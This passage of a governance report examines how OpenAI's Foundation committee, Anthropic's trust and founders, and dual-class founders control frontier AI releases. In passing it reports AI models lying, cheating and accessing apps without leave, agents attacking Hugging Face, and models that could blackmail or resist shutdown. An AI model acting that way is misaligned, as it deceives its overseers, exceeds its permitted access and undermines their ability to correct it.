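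The decision did OpenAI some harm. It came a day before the company's annual developer event, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so customers still had something new to buy. OpenAI also kept the underlying model and continued training it. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the successor, is dated 17 November, so the replacement came between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch.

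Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, since every developer has a financial reason to sell the best model. He wants governments to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC was meant to partly address this objection by giving the final say to people who are not allowed to consider money. If management made the decision alone, the public was relying on its goodwill, which could fade when the next model is more valuable or a rival is closer.

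### The case against the committee

Critics of the arrangement mostly accept that the SSC has real legal power, but doubt that its members are independent enough, or have enough help, to use it.

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them also sat on the company's board, so when the Foundation's board considers dismissing the company's directors, most of its members are considering whether to dismiss themselves. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July and run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

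The dual directors owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quotes two former OpenAI employees who disagree about how much this helps. Page Hedley, who helped to organise the petitions, thinks the overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire. Todor Markov thinks the duty partly makes up for the overlap, because it gives the attorneys general something to enforce.

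The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It receives extra shares only if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC. The effect on any one release is probably tiny, since a delay of a few weeks in 2026 would hardly affect whether the shares rise that much by 2040. The bias might matter more if the SSC were considering a pause of several years.

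Staffing looks like a more serious weakness. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that anyone works for it full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

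That is an odd description of a body that can veto the company's safety decisions. It also suggests that the lack of staff is partly the Foundation's own choice. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore have asked for its own team of engineers. The Foundation's board may not see a need for one because it shares nine of its members with the company.

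Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The board resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's powers is unpublished, and so is its contract with the company. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A narrow definition would let management treat a risky decision as ordinary business, so directors could weigh profit and the committee could not veto it.

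### OpenAI's answer

The Foundation's strongest reply was to appoint Paul Christiano on 9 September. He joined the SSC and became the second Foundation director with no vote on the company's board, which he attends as an observer. The memorandum required a second such director within a year, and the Foundation appointed him about six weeks before the deadline.

Christiano's estimate of the risk of losing control of AI makes him an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted a compliant committee. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He was encouraged that other committee members took the issue seriously, but wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

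Christiano's expertise should help the committee ask better questions, but he is only one member and can't do the work of a full-time staff. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, counts nine overlapping directors out of eleven and credits the Foundation with meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

In November the company also began to admit outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could give the SSC information that doesn't pass through management. That would address the weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed, provided the assessors report to the committee as well as to the company and look at tests under way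 as well as finished models.

### What the attorneys general have done

California's attorney general can take a breach of the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter, but what they discuss is not public.

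His office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither attorney general is known to have sued OpenAI for breaking the 2025 terms. A suit would be hard to win on the public evidence, because the state would have to show that directors considered something other than the mission when they made or failed to make a safety decision.

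Musk's suit was the other threat to the arrangement. Obsolete reported in October 2025 that the judge thought she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue over it. The trial took place the following spring, and a year after the restructuring the Foundation still controlled the company on the terms the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI was still planning to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after the sale.

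The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by early September 2026, and the first would have been due around the end of October. There has been no press coverage of one since, though OpenAI could have posted it quietly. Even a report published on time might not reveal much about the SSC, because the memorandum does not require the company to describe the committee's decisions. The California investigation is a more promising source of information, since the state can ask what the committee knew in June.

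## How Anthropic's trust, founders and employees share control

Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which has a committee that can halt a model, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can only choose and remove directors, who supervise the managers responsible for releases. The founders control most other shareholder votes, and employees can settle some disputes between the founders' side and the trust.

### Five classes of share

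Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026. On the cover, the company calls its governance "novel". Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of share.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
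| F (one share) | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of that vote, and a majority of the founders decides how to cast it. According to Lichtenberg, if they cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of the seven founders still in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. If only three founders are left, two of them can control more than half of the general vote.

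Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. With the invented figures used earlier, a 10% stake put the threshold for delay at a μ of 0.05. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut their stake to about 2% and the threshold to 0.01, but they would keep the Class F votes. These thresholds leave out B, the personal downside of delay, which may matter far more to people who have spent years trying to stay ahead of OpenAI.

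### The trustees and their directors

The trust has five seats, and four people held them when Anthropic filed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
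- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so f, the controller's share of lost profit, is zero for them. Shareholders cannot vote a trustee out, though the other trustees might not renew the term of someone they find difficult.

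The trust had four of the board's seven seats when Anthropic filed, but one was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, traces how each director got the job. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the other three. The trust had thus chosen only half of the six sitting directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

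### If public shareholders want faster releases

Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious cannot elect any directors unless the founders agree with them or disagree among themselves. Anthropic tells buyers in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, among the largest outside owners, hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the shares, but their Class N shares carry no general votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from this kind of investor pressure.

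The founders therefore win if at least four of the seven agree. Investors would have their best chance if the founders split, because the Class F votes would then follow Class A, and the majority of Class A votes would decide the three seats outside the trust's control. The trust would still choose the other four.

Investors have more influence through Anthropic's need for money. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September, which is close to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic must pay this whether or not it has a new model on sale, which adds to C, the profit lost through a delay. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales would cover the first year, but it needs hundreds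 of billions more, so it cannot ignore what investors think.

Some investors are also suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, using up half of the $20 billion in conditional financing it had still agreed to provide. The chip maker AMD will pay a further $2.5 billion only as delivery and deployment of its chips reach agreed milestones. Such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though Zinner notes that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

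### If the trustees want to stop a release

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose the directors.

Kevin Frazier noted that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release, so the trustees would have to work in stages, starting by learning of the danger. The charter in force before the flotation required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary release would probably not trigger that warning, because selling access to Claude over the internet does not transfer the model itself.

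The trustees would next have to persuade the trust's directors. A Delaware board can overrule its managers on any business decision, so four directors could stop a release. But the trust's directors have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, so they could listen to the trustees and still approve the model. With one seat empty, a halt backed by all three of the trust's directors could have led to a three-three vote, and under the old charter Dario Amodei would have broken the tie.

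The trust's directors can raise safety concerns through the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan and Liddell were its only members at the time of the filing, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. No public document gives the committee a veto like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

The trust could replace its directors if they refused to act, but it doesn't fully control one of its four seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this "designated" director, and can also reject the director's removal unless the trust alleges misconduct. If the committee rejects either, employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts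 companies that have a controller, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

In a serious dispute, the trust could count on three board seats and the founders on three, and employees would decide whether the trust got its way on the seventh. Employees may care about safety, since many joined Anthropic for that reason, but they may also own shares that would rise in value after a successful launch.

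Management would usually win a dispute over a single release, because a model can go on sale long before the trust has changed the board. The trust would have a better chance in a dispute lasting months, over a pattern of releases or over the chief executive, but it could then face the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### If founders and employees want to overrule the trust

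Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Neither his summary of the filing nor the Reuters report includes the size of the majority they would need. A simple majority would leave the trust with little protection from the founders, who already hold 50.1% of the general vote.

The founders' Class A shares add about 7 points to their share of the general vote, bringing it to roughly 57%. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up with Class N shares together own about a third of the company, and none of those shares carries a general vote. The founders' tenth of the company is therefore at least a seventh of the Class A shares. If changing the trust took two-thirds of the general vote, the founders would need just over a fifth of the other votes. If it took 85%, they would need about two-thirds of the others. Mowshowitz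 gives employees a part, which suggests that the founders' votes are not enough on their own.

Anthropic had explained earlier, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, adds that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The lawyers presented this as a safeguard for shareholders.

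By September 2026 the charter itself gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also complained that the rules were undisclosed, four days before the filing.

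Stokel-Walker stresses that the structure is hard to change because several parties have to agree. That fits Mowshowitz's reading if founders and employees are the parties that matter. Their agreement would ordinarily be hard to get, since employees disagree about most things. It could be much easier to get in a crisis, as it was when OpenAI's staff united in 2023.

The balance of control shifts if the founders leave. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will have the most influence in the company once the Class F share is gone. Ordinary shareholders will gain control of the other three board seats. According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups whose three-year terms end in different years, so that a hostile investor cannot replace all the shareholder-elected directors in a single year. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. Its directors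 would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, even if the share's new holder had no commitment to that purpose.

### Claude Mythos and the abandoned promise to pause

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

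The company gave up about two months of general sales so that defenders could patch their software before attackers got a similar tool, and so that Anthropic could build its safeguards. In the inequality, Δp (the fall in the chance of disaster) was large at first and shrank as the patches and safeguards arrived.

Waiting probably did Anthropic only modest commercial harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. A company with such a lead is less likely to lose customers to a rival while it waits. Anthropic also earned goodwill from the organisations it helped and could keep selling its other models.

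Nothing public shows that the trust, its directors or the board's safety committee asked for the restriction. Managers may have made the decision alone, as they seem to have done when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. So the Mythos episode is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a valuable model, but it only weakly supports the claim that the company's share structure is the reason.

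The trust had a clearer opportunity to object earlier in the year, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the previous version, changes needed the board's approval and consultation with the trust. The trustees have not publicly objected.

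The trustees' silence does not show that they were weak, because a trustee who cared only about the public could have agreed with GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. GovAI largely accepted Kaplan's argument, noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and preferred an honest limit to a promise that nobody would keep. It also warned that many companies had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's. But the change removed the commitment that would have given the trustees the clearest ground for demanding a halt.

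### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus must describe the risks of buying the shares, and Anthropic's includes some unusual ones. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the company warned its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks" to society. Such warnings can make it easier for the company to be cautious later, because investors who have read that it may put its mission ahead of profit will struggle to claim that a costly delay surprised them.

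Mowshowitz was less impressed by Anthropic's prospectus. He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats making models follow human intentions as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for its mission while sounding as normal as possible. A prospectus is a sales document checked by lawyers, so its tone is a poor guide to what the founders would do in an emergency. But it does set expectations, and Anthropic chose not to prepare its new shareholders for large sacrifices.

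Political risk got more attention, including in the headline of Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The founders' votes can protect a chief executive from angry shareholders, but they cannot stop a government from punishing the company for its limits on military use.

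### How independent is the trust?

Supporters of the structure can point out that Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic but cannot choose any of its directors. Public investors who bought shares in November knew that they generally could not either. Frazier calls the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". The trustees have fewer conflicts of interest than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on OpenAI's company board.

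There is much less protection against the founders. They helped to choose the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Frazier thinks this could preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls relying on five people's character "a gamble of sorts". The founders' influence should fade as new trustees choose their own successors. But a founder now sits on the committee that can challenge one of the trust's directors, and the founders may be able to overrule the trust with employees' help. The trust suits a company whose founders are more careful than its investors, and would be much less useful if the founders became reckless.

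Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public offering to put more pressure on the arrangement. The trustees' expertise may then matter more. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its members' backgrounds support that view. Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis, and Fontaine and Stubbs know national security, which is useful when a model can hack. Anthropic describes AI safety as one of the trust's fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees has made a career of studying how AI systems go wrong.

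The trust initially included an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who became one of its first trustees in 2023. He left the following year and is now on OpenAI's safety committee. A trust that only chooses directors can often manage without such a researcher, because it judges people more often than test results. But if managers and safety staff disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. The trustees choose their own colleagues, and one of their five seats is still empty.

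## Dual-class shares, founders and the stock market

Anthropic's founders control the company through a single special share. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX use a more common device, dual-class shares. The founders keep shares with extra votes, usually ten each, and sell shares with one vote or none to the public. Other people then own most of the company and bear most of the cost of the founders' decisions.

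### The arithmetic of ten votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's fraction of the votes, V, is

V = 10s / (10s + 1 − s) = 10s / (1 + 9s)

A founder with 20% of the shares gets 71% of the votes, and one with 10% still gets 53%. The founder loses the majority only when the stake falls to one-eleventh, or 9.1%. This is why the founder in the earlier example could control a company with 10% of the equity.

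Non-voting shares let founders keep control with an even smaller stake. At Alphabet, 45% of the shares carry no vote, so someone who owned every ten-vote share would have a majority of the votes with just over 5% of the company. Alphabet also pays its employees in non-voting shares, and can issue more of them every year without weakening its founders' control.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Larry Page had 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% in April 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they hold a majority, but neither does alone, so they control the company only while they agree. Their shares with ten votes each make up about 6% of the company. They may also own non-voting shares, which the proxy statement's ownership table omits.

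Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of Meta's votes, according to the sponsors of a shareholder resolution listed in a database run by PRI, a UN-backed investor network (*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The attendance figures in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) imply that the company's ten-vote shares, nearly all of them his, make up about 13.5% of all shares and carry about 61% of the votes.

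After SpaceX's June flotation, Elon Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes at the company, which owns xAI, according to Fortune (2026). *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that his financial stake, about 42%, is much larger than the others'. The last column uses the earlier invented figures, in which a delay costs $1 billion and averts $2 billion of expected harm, and sets the personal cost B at zero.

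| Company | Controller | Share of the company | Share of votes | Delays if μ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | At least 6% | 52.7% | 0.03 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% | 0.07 |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 42% | 82.4% | 0.21 |

On money alone, Musk has the most reason of the four to hurry, though B may matter more to men this rich.

Musk's position is also the hardest to challenge. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, and Musk chooses those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. investingLive (2026) reported that he owned 93.6% of that class before the flotation. If Class B shares lose their extra votes when sold, as Alphabet's do, he could sell about nine-tenths of his and still choose most of the board.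 Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In a letter quoted by Fortune, investors complained that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

### What stock exchanges allow

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange call a company "controlled" if one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors, or leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee.

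SpaceX told investors that it would use these exemptions. Alphabet's founders together hold a majority of the votes, yet seven of its ten directors are independent and its main committees have no insiders. The exemptions matter for safety because a founder who controls the pay committee can decide whether managers lose money after an accident. Filling the committee with independent directors helps only partly, because the founder can vote them out.

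American exchanges do not limit votes per share or require extra votes to expire by a set date. Since 1994 their voting-rights rules have mainly stopped listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights. Other countries are stricter, though Britain and Germany have recently loosened their rules.

| Market | Most votes per share | When a founder's extra votes end |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Nasdaq | No limit | Only if the company's charter sets an end |
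| London | No limit | On transfer; no time limit for founders |
| Frankfurt | 10 | On transfer, or ten years after listing, which shareholders can extend by up to ten |
| Tokyo | The exchange reviews each structure | Depends on the terms it approves |
| Hong Kong | 10 | On transfer, or when the founder stops being a director |
| Shanghai (STAR Market) | 10 | On transfer, or when the founder stops being a director |

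Until 2021 London barred dual-class companies from its top listing tier. It then admitted them, but they could keep the dual-class structure for at most five years, and founders could use their extra votes for little except blocking a takeover or their own removal. In July 2024 the regulator dropped the time limit for founders and most of the restrictions on how they could use those votes. Germany banned multiple-vote shares in 1998 and legalised them again in December 2023 to draw start-ups to the stock market.

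Japanese companies can reach the same result indirectly, by giving one vote to every ten founder shares and one to every hundred ordinary shares, but very few have done so. Hong Kong has allowed innovative companies to list with extra-vote shares since 2018, and Shanghai's technology market has done so since 2019. Both require one vote per share for some decisions, such as choosing independent directors.

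The German limits are part of company law, so they would still apply to a German stock corporation that listed in New York. A founder with 15% of such a company's shares would start with 64% of the votes, and that would fall to 15% when the extra votes expired. London's and Hong Kong's limits are listing rules, which a company can avoid by listing elsewhere. No frontier developer has listed in London, Frankfurt or Tokyo, so nobody has seen how these rules would affect one.

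### A founder nobody can dismiss

When a listed company holds back a product, its share price may fall the same day. Managers who fear that fall sometimes cut corners on safety. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at American firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep holding the product back even if the price falls.

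In 2022, Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality despite shareholders' objections. He cut jobs elsewhere, but the virtual reality division still lost more than $13 billion that year. He could have defended a large safety budget in the same way.

The same job security protects a careless founder. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. The company released its next model, Grok 4, a day later and apologised that weekend. Musk controlled the company, so nobody there could have dismissed him for the episode or made him postpone the launch.

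If a founder cannot be removed, the B term in the inequality no longer includes fear of dismissal. No other incentive for caution replaces it, so the decision depends more on μ, the weight the founder gives to other people's losses, and on how much the founder hates losing to a rival.

Some founders with extra votes are less secure. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman that matched 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and followed their chief executives after the companies went public. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class firms and 4.4 at the others. Takeovers accounted for the whole gap. Chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at almost the same rate in both groups, about 7% a year, and bad performance was equally likely to be the cause.

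But in many dual-class companies the chief executive does not hold the extra votes. An earlier study of American IPOs found that the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of the dual-class companies. Averages across dual-class companies are therefore a poor guide to Musk or Zuckerberg.

### What studies of dual-class companies measured

Nearly all the research is about whether unequal votes are good for investors. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled the first full dataset of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. The researchers calculated each company's Tobin's q, the ratio of its market value to the cost of its assets, and found that it was lower the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their financial stake.

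They then tried to isolate causal effects, using traits such as whether a company was named after a person. The effect of votes almost vanished, while companies in which insiders had a larger claim on profits still tended to be worth more. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this method settles causation, since naming a company after its founder may itself affect its value. Still, the remaining result is what the inequality would predict, because controllers with a small share of the profits, f, spend other people's money more freely, on safety or on anything else.

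Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tracked the valuations of 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 against those of similar single-class companies. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches. The advantage lasted about six years, and from the seventh year the dual-class companies traded at a discount to their matches. Insiders had meanwhile sold shares but kept their votes, and the discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership had widened. Only about 18% of dual-class companies gave up unequal votes within nine years.

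Alphabet listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are long past the favourable period. The paper recommends that extra votes expire, though no earlier than seven years after flotation. Germany's ten-year limit fits that advice, but London moved in the opposite direction in 2024.

Investors have become more willing to buy shares in dual-class companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 dual-class companies among 90 American IPOs in 2025, or 41%, compared with 10% of all those since 1980. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 were dual-class. He also compared returns over the three years after listing with those of established companies of similar size and valuation. Dual-class technology companies beat them by 18.6 percentage points on average, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. These averages don't show that the voting structure caused the difference,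 because founders whom investors are most eager to back can more easily demand extra votes.

None of these studies counted accidents or pollution. Adams and Ferreira's survey covers value, pay, boards, acquisitions and financial reporting, and leaves open whether powerful founders would help with a problem like global warming or make it worse. The closest evidence on disclosure is mildly encouraging. One study they cite found that dual-class companies volunteer more earnings forecasts, particularly when the news is bad, though warning investors about weak earnings is quite different from telling the public that a model deceives its testers.

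### How outside shareholders voted on AI

If founders' votes were the only obstacle to safety proposals, outside shareholders would be voting for them. Meta and Alphabet held their annual meetings in May and June 2026, and both boards opposed every shareholder proposal. Neither company publishes results by class of share, but one can estimate the outside vote by assuming that all the ten-vote shares sided with the board and subtracting their votes from the totals. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from corporate filings, does this for Alphabet. The estimates for Meta come from applying the same method to its published totals.

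| Proposal | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of its chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
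| Meta: one vote per share | 26.4% | 84.9% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want equal votes, but the founders' shares outvoted them. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Some investors may have agreed with the proposals' aims but thought the wording poor, or trusted the board to do the work. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that one share, one vote would make these companies more careful. Nearly two-thirds of outside votes were cast against a proposal that requested only a report on data, or abstained, and a costly delay to a model would be a far greater sacrifice for the same investors.

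The proposals were also modest. They dealt with data, misinformation and committee charters, and none called for either company to hold back a dangerous model or spend a fixed sum on safety. A Meta proposal that called only for a report on building child safety into executives' pay won about 11% of the outside vote.

Support among outside shareholders can be higher. *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), from ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, reports that a 2025 proposal on online hate got more than 46% support, excluding Zuckerberg's votes. By the method used in the table, a proposal on antisemitism and hate got about 21% in 2026.

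Proposals like these are usually advisory even if they pass, so their main use is to embarrass a board into acting. In October 2025, Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once that year. The company cited its committees when it opposed the charter proposal.

### What a stock market listing changes

Listing on a stock exchange affects a developer's incentives even if new shareholders have no real vote. The effect of a delay on the share price is public, and it directly changes the wealth of employees who own shares. Founders usually sell some of their shares over time, which reduces their financial stake in the company. If the prospectus leaves out something important, buyers can sue even if the omission was an honest mistake. Listing also gives the company access to far more money, which it can use to fund safety research or to race faster.

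Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether listed companies cause more harm than private ones. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and incurred fewer environmental penalties, but private companies owned by investment funds did no better than listed ones. OpenAI, which has taken billions from outside investors, looks more like the fund-owned companies. Hao Liang and colleagues found that workplace injury rates fell after companies went public, which they attributed to closer scrutiny. Injuries are easy to count and regulators already collect data on them, so scrutiny may do less to reduce risks that outsiders cannot measure.

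Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. After listing, the quality of companies' own research fell and some of their best inventors left. A developer that relies on a few safety researchers might reasonably worry about that.

### Why OpenAI postponed

In an interview published by Fortune on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He also said he was happy to do the work on safety and alignment "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

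The timing suggests that safety was not the only reason for OpenAI's delay in listing. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By 25 June, the New York Times was reporting that the company leaned towards 2027. Both came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

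Ma gives a more ordinary explanation for the hesitation in June. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its record flotation and then quickly fallen, which was a bad sign for the next giant AI listing. War with Iran had also unsettled markets, which were still volatile in September.

By then OpenAI had another reason to wait to go public, which mixed safety with self-interest. A prospectus would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack while the company was still investigating it, and buyers could have sued over any errors. Private investors were also still willing to fund OpenAI, so it could wait more easily than a developer short of cash.

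Altman's argument is also weaker for OpenAI than for most companies. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety matters. If these protections remain after a listing, public investors could not order a release. They could still make a delay more painful by selling their shares, so his argument has some force. Most likely, OpenAI was already inclined to wait, and the summer's incidents made waiting wiser and easier to explain.

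Anthropic went ahead with its listing. On the day Fortune published Altman's interview, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Berkowitz and Phifer thought that Altman's choice put pressure on Amodei. Six weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus, and its shares began trading in November. Public shareholders cannot outvote its founders and trust, but they can sell their shares. The shares have traded for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell whether the price has changed the company's behaviour.

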